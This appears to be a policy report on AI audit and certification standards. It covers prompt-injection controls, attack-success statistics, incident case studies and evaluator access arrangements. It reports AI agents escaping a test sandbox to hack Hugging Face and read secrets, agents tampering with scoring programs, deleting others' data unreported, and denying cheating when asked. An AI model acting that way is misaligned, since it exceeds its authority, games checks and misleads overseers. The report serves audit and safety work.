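AIUC-1 also contains controls that limit what an agent can do after an attacker has fooled it. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, written for the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, describes an agent that might issue an unauthorised refund. The agent could use only approved tools and could not exceed set transaction limits. Every action would be recorded, and testers would try to make the agent exceed its authority. A similar control might stop the hospital's assistant from sending files to any outside address, even if the hidden sentence had deceived the model.

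AIUC recommends that auditors rely on these records of actions rather than a model's account of its reasoning, which may not reflect the steps the model took. This advice is especially sensible for prompt injection, because an agent that has followed malicious instructions in an email could also give a misleading explanation of its actions.

NIST's outline has no control written specifically for prompt injection. In the nearest example, NIST suggests checking input for system commands, much as companies detect SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. The comparison is limited because database commands have a fixed grammar that software can recognise, while an instruction such as "please forward this file to Dr Smith" is ordinary English and may be a legitimate request. NIST may deal with this in its later volumes on generative AI and agents, where the problem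 mainly arises.

The table compares the standards by the same four kinds of check as before.

| Standard | Policy exists | Suitable design | Operated over a period | Outcome test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Yes | Yes | In part, from samples at audit visits | Organisation decides |
| STAR for AI Level 1 | Company's own answer | Company's own answer | No | No |
| AI Controls Matrix, with an auditor who follows the guide | Yes | Yes | In part, from samples | Yes, for some controls |
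| AIUC-1 | Yes | Yes | In part, from the audit and repeated tests | Yes, at least every three months |
| NIST overlays (outline) | Assumed | Suggested | Monitoring suggested | Penetration testing among the possible controls |

### How many attacks may succeed?

An outcome test is much more useful if a buyer knows what result counts as a pass. The Alliance's guide asks auditors to judge how well a model resists manipulation, but sets no maximum share of attacks that may succeed. NIST's outline says companies should not deploy models that miss their quality targets, but each organisation sets its own targets. CompliancePoint's summary of AIUC-1 describes a testing programme but gives no numerical pass threshold. AIUC's consultation response calls for each assessment to record the acceptance criteria and leaves the customer to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable.

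There are good reasons not to set one maximum attack success rate for every system. A 1% rate might be acceptable for an assistant that only suggests restaurants but not for one that can send medical records. A test with a fixed set of attacks would also become easier to pass as developers trained their models to resist them. But if results aren't published, buyers won't know whether one certified system resists attacks much better than another.

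Even a perfect score can leave a lot of risk. If testers try 100 prompt injections and none works, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence and assuming attacks succeed independently. At that rate, an attacker who sent 100 similar emails would have a 95% chance of at least one success. With 300 failed attempts, the testers could rule out rates above about 1%, but at a 1% rate, an attacker who sent 100 emails would still have a 63% chance of at least one success. Skilled attackers would do better because they learn from each failure.

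### What happens when the model changes

A test result describes one version of a system, and AI companies often replace the model or rewrite its instructions. If these changes come at random times, the average wait until the next test is six months with yearly testing and about six weeks with quarterly testing. AIUC-1's quarterly tests are therefore a clear advantage, although a vendor that changed its model the day after a test could still wait three months for the next one.

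Under the other standards, it is more up to the company to notice that a change is important. The Alliance's guide tells auditors to confirm that a company rechecks its controls after significant model updates, and that independent audits happen at least yearly and cover major changes. NIST suggests scanning for weaknesses after significant changes to the model. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an auditor can ask at the yearly visit how the company handled its updates.

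AIUC's consultation response has the most useful definition of a significant change, which includes a new model version or supplier, new system instructions, new tools and wider permissions. The company recommends repeating only the tests that a change affects, which would make frequent testing cheaper. However, these are proposals for financial institutions, and some AIUC-1 certificates may not depend on them.

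AIUC also argues that testing the underlying model alone can't show whether a finished product is properly controlled. A model might be harmless when it drafts replies for a nurse to check but dangerous when it can send them itself. The hospital can therefore learn little about its vendor's assistant from a certificate held by the company that trained the model.

### Who holds certificates

Some large AI developers hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. In November 2024, Amazon Web Services announced one covering four named services, and Anthropic announced its own in January 2025. These certificates concern how a company manages AI and do not show that a particular model passed a safety test.

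AIUC-1 certificates go to individual products. KPMG (2026) announced in August that it had received one for aIQ Capture, a platform it developed, after more than 900 technical tests. Clients using any other KPMG AI tool can't rely on that certificate. The firm also holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The number of AIUC-1 tests is encouraging, but a buyer would need to know how many were prompt injections and how many of those succeeded.

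Fieldguide, which sells software to auditors, gained a certificate for its Field Agents in May after an audit by Schellman (Bramwell, 2026, *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification*). BlackLine, which sells accounting software, was certified in November (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). All three companies announced that they were the first of their kind to be certified, as a Big Four accounting firm, an AI platform for audit and advisory work, and an "agentic financial operations platform" respectively. Part of the attraction of certification is clearly commercial, as it is with ISO 27001.

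Fieldguide's platform also supports AIUC-1 audits, which gives the company a second connection to the scheme. This is another example of how closely the companies in this small market depend on one another, though it doesn't mean that Fieldguide's own audit was lenient.

### The case for the standards without incident figures

The AI standards are too new for a convincing comparison of incident rates; AIUC-1 has existed for less than two years. By the formula used earlier, even if certification halved the yearly chance of a serious incident from 2% to 1%, researchers would need about 2,300 firm-years in each group to detect the difference reliably. Because AIUC-1 certifies products, a study would also have to separate incidents involving the certified product from the company's other incidents.

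In its consultation response, AIUC bases its case on the design of the controls. The refund example is hypothetical, and the company chose not to submit a case study. Its strongest proposal is a common vocabulary for incidents and near misses. Each report would record what failed, the harm, how long detection took, and which control prevented or limited the loss.

Breach databases usually omit that last item because they leave out attacks that failed. If a hospital's AI assistant tried to forward a patient's file and a restriction on outside addresses stopped it, a breach database would have no record of the attempt. Under AIUC's proposal, the hospital would report a near miss and name the restriction that stopped it. Many such reports could show which controls work, although companies that monitor their agents closely would report more near misses than careless ones.

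The standards can also give buyers a minimum to ask for. A hospital with no AI specialists could more easily require quarterly test attacks on an assistant than design them. *What to Make of AIUC-1* accepts that the scheme gives vendors a structured way to answer buyers' questions, but says the certificate's weight will depend on the scheme's structure, governance and acceptance in the market.

Some of the marketing goes further. In a press release from Fieldguide (2026), AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani said auditors could now "confidently certify AI agents are safe to deploy for enterprises". AIUC's consultation response is more careful. It describes an assessment as evidence about a particular configuration, with stated limitations and remaining risks, and leaves the decision to the institution that will use the system. That position is easier to defend, because nobody has yet shown how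 well passing an assessment predicts safe behaviour in use.

Insurance could eventually provide that evidence. An insurer learns about losses that companies would not disclose publicly, and AIUC also sees the results of repeated tests. It could record the share of attacks that succeeded against each certified product, then check whether the products that resisted more attacks later had fewer claims, after adjusting for how widely customers used them and what the agents could do. This comparison would be more useful than publishing only a low claims rate for certified products, which would have the same problems as the 92% claim for Cyber Essentials.

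## Would these controls have prevented the AI incidents so far?

Existing catalogues contain controls that address the causes of most well-documented AI incidents. Four of five such incidents from 2025 and 2026 were ordinary security failures, such as a weak password or a key that nobody had revoked, at companies that had advertised SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates. In the fifth, OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's systems. Catalogues include ways to contain such agents, but they set no limit on how often a model may misbehave.

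| Incident | Main cause | Reports and certificates | Could an ordinary audit have found the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| McHire, June 2025 | Forgotten test account with the password 123456 | SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 in 2019; unclear in 2025 | Yes, from a full list of accounts |
| Drift, August 2025 | Stolen access tokens, after months of unnoticed intrusion | SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 | Unclear |
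| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Tampered security scanner that could read release passwords | SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 | Yes, if the auditor examined the release process |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026 | AI agents that broke out of a test environment | Unclear whether any covered the test environment | In part |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Key exposed in May and never revoked | New SOC 2 Type 2 report, apparently issued beforehand | In part |

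### A forgotten account at a hiring chatbot

Paradox.ai makes McHire, a recruitment chatbot that 90% of McDonald's franchisees use. In June 2025 the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry logged in as the administrator of a test restaurant by typing 123456 as both username and password. Their account on ian.sh, *Would you like an IDOR with that?*, describes a second flaw. McHire did not check whether a user had permission to see an applicant's record, so the researchers could open any of them. They say this made the personal data of more than 64 million applicants accessible.

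The known harm was much smaller. According to Paradox's *Responsible Security Update* (2025), the researchers viewed five applicants' details, and nobody else had logged in to the account since 2019. The company also says most of the chat records contained no personal data, so the figure of 64 million may be too high. It may come from the numbering of the records, which had reached about that point.

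Paradox (2019) announced that it had completed ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type 2 audits in February 2019, the year it set up the test account. Its website still advertised third-party certification in 2026, but it is unclear whether the ISO 27001 certificate and SOC 2 report were both current in June 2025. In *You Deserve Some Cybersecurity Today*, published in Communications of the ACM, the security architect Ermis Catevatis lists the missing controls, including regular access reviews and automatic removal of unused accounts, and says that SOC 2 and ISO 27001 both describe them.

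An auditor who checked a sample of departed employees would not have found the account, because it belonged to a test restaurant, not a person. A list of all accounts sorted by last login date would have put it near the top. The audit's scope may also have played a part. Paradox told Krebs on Security (2025), a security news site, that it did not hold its contractors to its internal standards at the time of the 2019 audit.

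The missing permission check was harder to find because it was a mistake in the software. A penetration tester ought to catch that kind of mistake, but Paradox says none of its penetration tests did. Outcome tests can miss flaws, just as samples of records can, because testers have limited time and may never try the right page.

### Stolen tokens at Drift

Drift is an AI chat agent that businesses connect to their other systems, such as Salesforce, which stores customer records. Its owner, Salesloft, kept access tokens for these connections. CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access* reports that intruders entered Salesloft's account on GitHub, where companies store code, as early as March 2025. They were active there until June and later took the tokens from Drift's cloud systems.

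*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that from 8 to 18 August the attackers used the tokens to export large volumes of customers' data, and then searched it for more passwords and keys. Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to The Hacker News' *Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI* (2025). The chatbot's AI model had no known part in the attack, and any software with the same connections would have carried the same risk.

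A few weeks before the thefts, Salesloft stated on its *Security & Compliance* page that auditors examined Drift under SOC 2 Type 2 and recertified the company's ISO 27001 programme every year. It also advertised round-the-clock monitoring. SOC 2 and ISO 27001 both cover monitoring and credential protection, so their lists of controls had no obvious gap.

It is harder to say whether an auditor could have found the weakness, because Salesloft's public explanation did not cover how the intruders got into GitHub or why the tokens were stored where the intruders could reach them. An auditor might have confirmed that monitoring worked on the systems customers use without checking whether it also covered the GitHub account. An audit report on a period that ended before March 2025 would have covered only the time before the intruders got in.

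### Two compromises at LiteLLM

LiteLLM, whose software connects other programs to AI models, ran a security scan as part of its automated release process. In March 2026 attackers tampered with the scanner, Trivy. When LiteLLM ran it, the attackers obtained LiteLLM's publishing passwords and used them to release two malicious versions of the software.

Dholakia and Jaff, who run LiteLLM, identify three causes in *Security Townhall Updates* (2026). LiteLLM ran every step of the process in one shared environment, so the scanner could read passwords it did not need. Those passwords were long-lived. The company also had not specified which version of the scanner to use, so it installed the tampered one automatically. Dholakia and Jaff say the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes.

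The security company CloudSEK estimates that the attack affected 2,500 organisations, according to SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026). CloudSEK based this estimate on a reconstruction of who was exposed, and says it needs independent verification.

LiteLLM's website listed SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 certifications at the time, TechInformed reports. An auditor who examined the release process could have seen all three causes, since they were ordinary settings. But an auditor who only checked whether LiteLLM scanned its software would have recorded the scan as a strength, even though the attackers got in through it. The case is poor evidence about what careful auditors miss, because Delve had handled the company's earlier certification.

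LiteLLM's *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available*, apparently published before the second compromise in October, announced a new report, with Vanta replacing Delve as the compliance company.

That compromise began in May, when someone at the company posted a file containing a master key in a public code repository. Wang (2026) writes in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* that colleagues quickly noticed, removed the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but never revoked the master key. On 10 October an attacker used that key to enter an experimental tool. The attacker found a token there with full control of LiteLLM's GitHub account, and published another malicious version on 21 October.

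This version had about 49,000 downloads in roughly two hours, according to the security company Wiz (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). The number of victims may be much lower, because automated systems can download the same package repeatedly. Five days after the attack, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

An auditor had a reasonable chance of finding the key. It remained valid for almost five months, and the company had already decided to revoke it. An auditor who picked the May incident from a list and checked each promised action would have seen that the key had not been revoked. But LiteLLM could have left an experimental tool out of the audit's scope, and the auditor could have sampled other incidents.

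A yearly audit would not have caught another of the weaknesses. LiteLLM normally required an account tied to a physical device in its office to approve each release. In the week of the attack, it relaxed this rule to speed up releases, letting any two engineers approve one, and the attacker had stolen tokens from two engineers. Wang points out that the attacker could have removed the rule anyway with the owner's token, so keeping it might only have made the attack easier to notice.

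Long-lived credentials contributed to both compromises. After the March compromise, LiteLLM planned to replace its publishing passwords with short-lived ones, but the token the attacker found in October was in a different system. The company could have honestly answered yes to a checklist question about whether it had corrected the causes of its last incident.

### Prompt injection

None of the published accounts of these four incidents lists prompt injection as a cause. Carroll and Curry tried it on McHire's chatbot while applying for a job, but the chatbot seemed to be limited to prepared replies. That restriction is an effective defence, but a company can't use it for an agent that has to read ordinary emails and act on them.

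Known defences only partly protect such agents. *Latest News* from Gray Swan, a company that tests and sells AI security, summarises a competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 prompt injection attacks on 13 leading models. At least one attack succeeded against every model. Gray Swan also runs wider competitions that include jailbreaks, in which a user persuades a model to break its own rules. In one held in November 2026, the success rate of attempts ranged from 0.3% to 11.4% across 24 models.

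If attempts succeed independently, an attacker would need about 1,000 tries to have a 95% chance of breaking the strongest model and about 25 for the weakest. Choosing a stronger model therefore gives a company much more protection, but not enough to let the model send patients' files anywhere. The company still needs to restrict the agent's actions, and an auditor can check those restrictions by asking for the list of permitted actions and trying an action that isn't on it.

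### Agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents escaped from the environment where OpenAI was testing them and broke into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and datasets. They were looking for answers to a cybersecurity test, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). No outside attacker had given them malicious instructions.

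The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face breach only a week later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

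The agents' behaviour caused the harm, but ordinary controls could have limited it. ISO 27001 lists controls such as separating networks, fixing known flaws and monitoring for unusual activity. OpenAI had warning signs weeks before the breach, so an auditor who sampled earlier alerts and checked how staff had responded might have found the weakness in monitoring. A capable agent could still have escaped a well-separated network, but it would have had less time if someone had responded to the alerts.

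An auditor might not have examined the systems involved, however. A company can get a SOC 2 report that covers the products it sells but not its research systems. An AIUC-1 certificate applies to a particular product, and these agents included a model that OpenAI had not yet released. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) notes that OpenAI's 37-page account leaves open which standards and controls the industry should adopt. The question matters beyond OpenAI because Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models hacked real systems during testing.

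Some evidence suggests that monitoring would help. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, includes 25 cases in which an agent both exceeded its authority and deceived someone. No agent in these cases effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all. That may not last, since in July OpenAI's agents could read secrets that included credentials for the company's own monitoring tool.

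### Could a buyer learn from a certificate how often a model cheats?

No current certificate would give a buyer this information, although models differ widely. Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, in December 2026. It measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks and covers 20 models, including the seven in the table. The figures for Claude Fable 5.2, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's article about the tracker.

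| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the program that scores its work, reaches a goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one test, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file another team was still using and didn't report it. An agent that did the same with a hospital's records could cause serious harm without any attacker.

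An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate concerns how a company manages AI, so it would not show any difference between Google's three models in the table, whose cheating rates run from 8.0% to 62.8%. A SOC 2 report would cover cheating only if the vendor chose to promise a maximum rate. AIUC-1 comes closest, because it requires regular tests of a particular product. However, Gray Swan's agents cheated on ordinary tasks with nobody attacking them, and a test made up mostly of attacks could miss that. Even if AIUC's testers measured cheating, a buyer who saw only the certificate would not know the rate.

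A buyer would do better to ask the vendor which model its product uses and look that model up in the tracker. The exact figures are uncertain, though, because Gray Swan may have run each model as few as 125 times (25 scenarios, with each variant repeated five times). With 125 runs, a rate of 0.8% would be a single case of cheating, and the true rate could be as high as about 4%. The order of the best models is therefore uncertain, but the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large to be due to chance.

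The rates also depend on the tasks. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) cites earlier reviews of hacking tests that found cheating in 0.3% of logs and in 3.4% of successful attempts. His own study of 22 models found cheating in 37.1% of the attempts that passed. So a vendor's product might cheat much more or less often than the tracker suggests, especially if its instructions and tools differ from those in Gray Swan's tests.

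Kouremetis also tested a simple control, an instruction not to cheat. His strictest instructions reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% overall, but four models cheated more. A catalogue could easily require such an instruction, and vendors could then truthfully say they had the control even if it made their models cheat more.

The UK's AI Security Institute found that all five leading models it tested on hacking tasks cheated, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Asking the model therefore can't replace a test, and an auditor would need to read the record of what the agent did.

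### What the incident records leave out

These five incidents can show whether catalogues contain a relevant control, but not how often certified companies have incidents. They are well known because the companies or outside researchers published the causes. Nobody has counted how many similar AI systems ran without an incident over the same period, or how many of those belonged to certified companies.

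Paradox, Salesloft and LiteLLM had all advertised both SOC 2 and ISO 27001. This is weak evidence against either one unless we know what share of comparable companies had done the same. Lists of the largest breaches have the same limitation.

The proportion of ordinary security failures also depends on what counts as an AI incident. McHire, Drift and LiteLLM are AI products, but the attackers and researchers got in without exploiting an AI model. Someone who counted only harm caused by a model's behaviour would drop all four of those incidents and keep the one at Hugging Face. The four-to-one split results from how the cases were chosen and is not an estimate of where most AI risk lies.

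Public databases don't solve these problems. The AI Incident Database, which collects published reports of harm involving AI, lists the systems allegedly involved in the Hugging Face case, its date and 12 reports about it. The number of reports reflects how much attention an incident received, and undisclosed incidents can't appear. The database's entries don't routinely record which certificates a company held, what they covered or which control failed. METR's collection is also selective, since it includes 18 incidents from METR's own tests of models but leaves out some of the cheating found in those tests.

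The catalogues are so long that an investigator who already knows the cause of an incident can nearly always find a control that fits, which makes them look better in hindsight than they are. A fairer test would be to give auditors pre-incident records from several companies without telling them which company later had an incident. If the auditors found the forgotten account or the unrevoked key, and did not report equally serious gaps everywhere else, that would be much better evidence that an audit could have prevented the harm.

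## What does this imply for governing AI through audits?

The security record suggests that an AI audit will help most if someone other than the company chooses and pays the auditor, and if the auditor attacks the system that customers use. Few of the audits AI companies are now arranging meet both conditions. But most of these arrangements are only months old, so governments can still introduce audits in a way that shows whether the audits prevent incidents.

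### The White House Accord

In September 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with the Trump administration. The Accord gave no dates, but the companies agreed on deadlines with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each company will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

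The controls are meant "to ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Accessing systems in unexpected ways is a fairly good description of what OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

The commitments leave most of the important choices to the companies. Each company hires its own auditor, and the commitments set no deadline for the auditor to finish. The companies will hire their auditors a month before their internal minimum standards are due. An auditor who checks a company against its own standards learns whether it keeps its promises, which is roughly what a SOC 2 examination shows. A company can make this check easier to pass by setting low standards.

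The Biden administration's 2023 agreement with seven AI companies had a similar gap. It promised some third-party oversight, but O'Brien and Miller pointed out that it did not specify who would audit the technology.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have described their own arrangements in more detail. In October, Anthropic gave a team from METR, the nonprofit evaluator, employee-like access (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team has six members and Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. The table compares these terms with those of three other arrangements.

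| Auditor or evaluator | Who chooses | Who pays | What it sees | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors under the Accord | The company | Presumably the company | Not specified in the December commitments | Not specified |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors | Much of what an employee sees | Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Less than METR | Narrower rights to publish than METR |
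| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves the staff | Transluce, with OpenAI covering computing costs | A handful of models, selected tests and past records | OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |

Donations fund METR, although AI companies also let it use their models for free. The consulting firm Accenture has a more ordinary commercial relationship with Anthropic. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better.

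OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception, and states that the access is not "employee-like". Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. METR will examine OpenAI's largest training run of its kind. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) likens Goodfire's role to contract work. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of a pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give evaluators employee-level access.

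The restriction on internal-only models matters because the agents that broke into Hugging Face included a model that OpenAI had not released. If Transluce found a similar problem in such a model, it could tell a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board but not the public. Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo Research establishes it independently. The protocols in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also allow OpenAI to ask evaluators to delay publication.

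How much outsiders learn from an audit can depend on what the company redacts. When METR reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risk in March, Anthropic made five redactions, and METR (2026) judged that the missing passages would not have improved public understanding much. In the autumn METR assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted evidence, but other experts can't check its reasoning.

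### New York City's audits of hiring software

The closest evidence on compulsory AI audits comes from New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023. The law bars employers from using software that scores or ranks job applicants unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the software.

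The auditor calculates a ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group:

impact ratio = selection rate for the group ÷ selection rate for the most selected group

If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low one and still comply.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. We can't calculate a compliance rate from these numbers, because the law covers only tools that play a large part in the decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. The 18 audits would mean that 90% of covered employers had posted one if 20 employers used covered tools, but only 9% if 200 did. An employer whose audit would show an embarrassing ratio also has a reason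 to decide that the law doesn't apply to its tool.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a report on enforcement. The city department responsible for it had relied mainly on complaints and received two in about two years. Three-quarters of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline did not reach the right department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. When the comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies, they found at least 17 potential cases.

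The companies did not pay the department, so a conflict of interest can't explain the gap between 1 and 17. Public inspectors can also miss problems if they lack time or expertise. New AI rules could avoid part of New York's difficulty by making companies register every system they use for a listed purpose, such as screening applicants, even if they think no audit is needed. Outsiders could then count the missing audits. Neither investigation measured whether the audits made hiring fairer.

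### What people want audits to do

Brundage and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that outside auditors verify the safety and security claims of leading AI developers at one of four levels of assurance. These range from time-limited examinations of particular systems to continuous verification, using methods meant to work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditors. Readers would then know how much an auditor might have missed, and would see that Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI and METR's access at Anthropic were not equivalent.

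Even a thorough audit can give the wrong answer if its tests are poor. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) warns that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies rarely make claims an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) offers a partial solution: developers state specific safety claims, and evaluators try to disprove them. One claim in Apollo's OpenAI pilot is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Cotra's objection is weaker for ordinary security, since auditors already know how to look for forgotten accounts and unrevoked keys.

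Supporters of insurance would tie certification to an insurance policy, as the company behind AIUC-1 plans to do, so that an insurer that accepts weak evidence pays for the mistake. But the insurer only has a financial reason to prevent losses it covers. If a policy pays at most $50 million and an accident costs $5 billion, the insurer bears 1% of the loss and has little reason to test for that accident. It also needs past claims to set a price, and there are none for a kind of disaster that has never happened.

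Direct regulation and liability don't depend on a company's willingness to be audited. A regulator can forbid a dangerous practice, and a court can make a company pay for harm whatever certificates it holds. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) proposes that courts award extra damages for a modest harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, which would give companies a reason to prevent disasters too large for them to pay for afterwards. But victims must first trace the harm to the company, which is hard when nobody notices a breach. Detailed rules can also fail, because firms that adopt the same control may implement it very differently. New York's experience shows that a legal duty achieves little if nobody enforces it.

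Some critics think audits mainly make companies look responsible. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR discloses that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. Unlike a bank, which can't dismiss its government examiners, Anthropic can end METR's access.

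METR's published criticisms of Anthropic are a reasonable reply to the charge that it only lends its name. In May, METR (2026) accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of a catastrophe from certain models automating research was very low, but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Still, METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion both times. The harder case will come when an evaluator thinks a company should stop using a model and the company disagrees, because Gyges is right that METR could not make the company stop.

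### Five design choices

The security record gives some support to each of five ways to improve AI audits, but the support varies greatly in kind.

| Design choice | Most relevant evidence | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A third party assigns and pays auditors | False reports that factories met pollution limits fell by 80% in Gujarat | Experiment, applied to AI by analogy |
| Outcome tests | Incidents fell by around 80% among advisers who had to pass hands-on security tests | Correlation, with no comparison group |
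| Scope covers the deployed system | Hackers took SK Telecom's data from a network outside its certificate | Analogy from individual cases |
| Renewal when the model changes | Microsoft and LiteLLM let controls lapse or relaxed them between audits | Analogy from individual cases |
| Compulsory incident reporting | Identity theft fell after US states passed breach disclosure laws | Correlation, with a comparison between states |

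Having an independent body assign auditors has the best evidence behind it, but this would be easier to do for ordinary AI vendors than for the largest developers. Any of several accounting firms could audit a company that sells AI-written notes to hospitals. A public body could collect a fee from each vendor, pay the auditors from the pooled fees and assign them by lottery. Few organisations can evaluate the most advanced models, so a lottery among them would change less.

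Rotating evaluators would also give more outsiders access to secrets. METR's *Updates* mentions two security incidents at METR in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public AI models and later probed METR's systems, though METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. An evaluator with employee-like access needs its own security checked, like any other supplier.

Small teams have used outcome tests to find weaknesses that developers missed. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and a two-person team later did the same at OpenAI. Both tests found new vulnerabilities, but this doesn't show that fixing them reduces incidents. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, says evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI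 Tools* (2026). Without repeatable tests, it would be hard to tell whether a company had improved or had faced a less skilled attacker.

Audits should cover models that a company uses internally, because employees and other systems are already exposed to them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began earlier in development. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whole companies, and METR designed the assessment to be repeated periodically.

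A test at each release can miss a model that the company never releases, so rules could require regular audits of the company as well as a shorter test after each significant change. The case for retesting after changes rests mostly on common sense, since no study has compared companies that do this with companies that wait for a yearly audit.

The evidence on incident reporting comes from laws that require companies to tell people when their data leaks. American states passed these laws in different years, so Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti could compare them in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011). They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by an average of 6.1%. The benefit is modest, and part of it may come from victims who protected themselves after a warning. The stronger reason to require reporting is that, without it, nobody can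 tell whether the other four measures work.

### Building a test into the rules

The Accord's six companies are too few for a convincing comparison of incident rates. Suppose the government had randomly chosen three of them for immediate audits and made the others wait. There are 20 ways to choose three companies from six, so even if all three audited companies then had fewer incidents than the other three, chance alone would produce that result one time in 20. Researchers would learn more about these companies from repeated attack tests and investigations of individual incidents.

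There are enough ordinary AI vendors to run a randomized experiment. For example, a health ministry might require 2,000 of them to get certified within two years. Auditors could not examine them all at once, so the ministry could use a lottery to give 1,000 vendors a deadline in the first year and the rest a deadline in the second, which would remove the selection effect.

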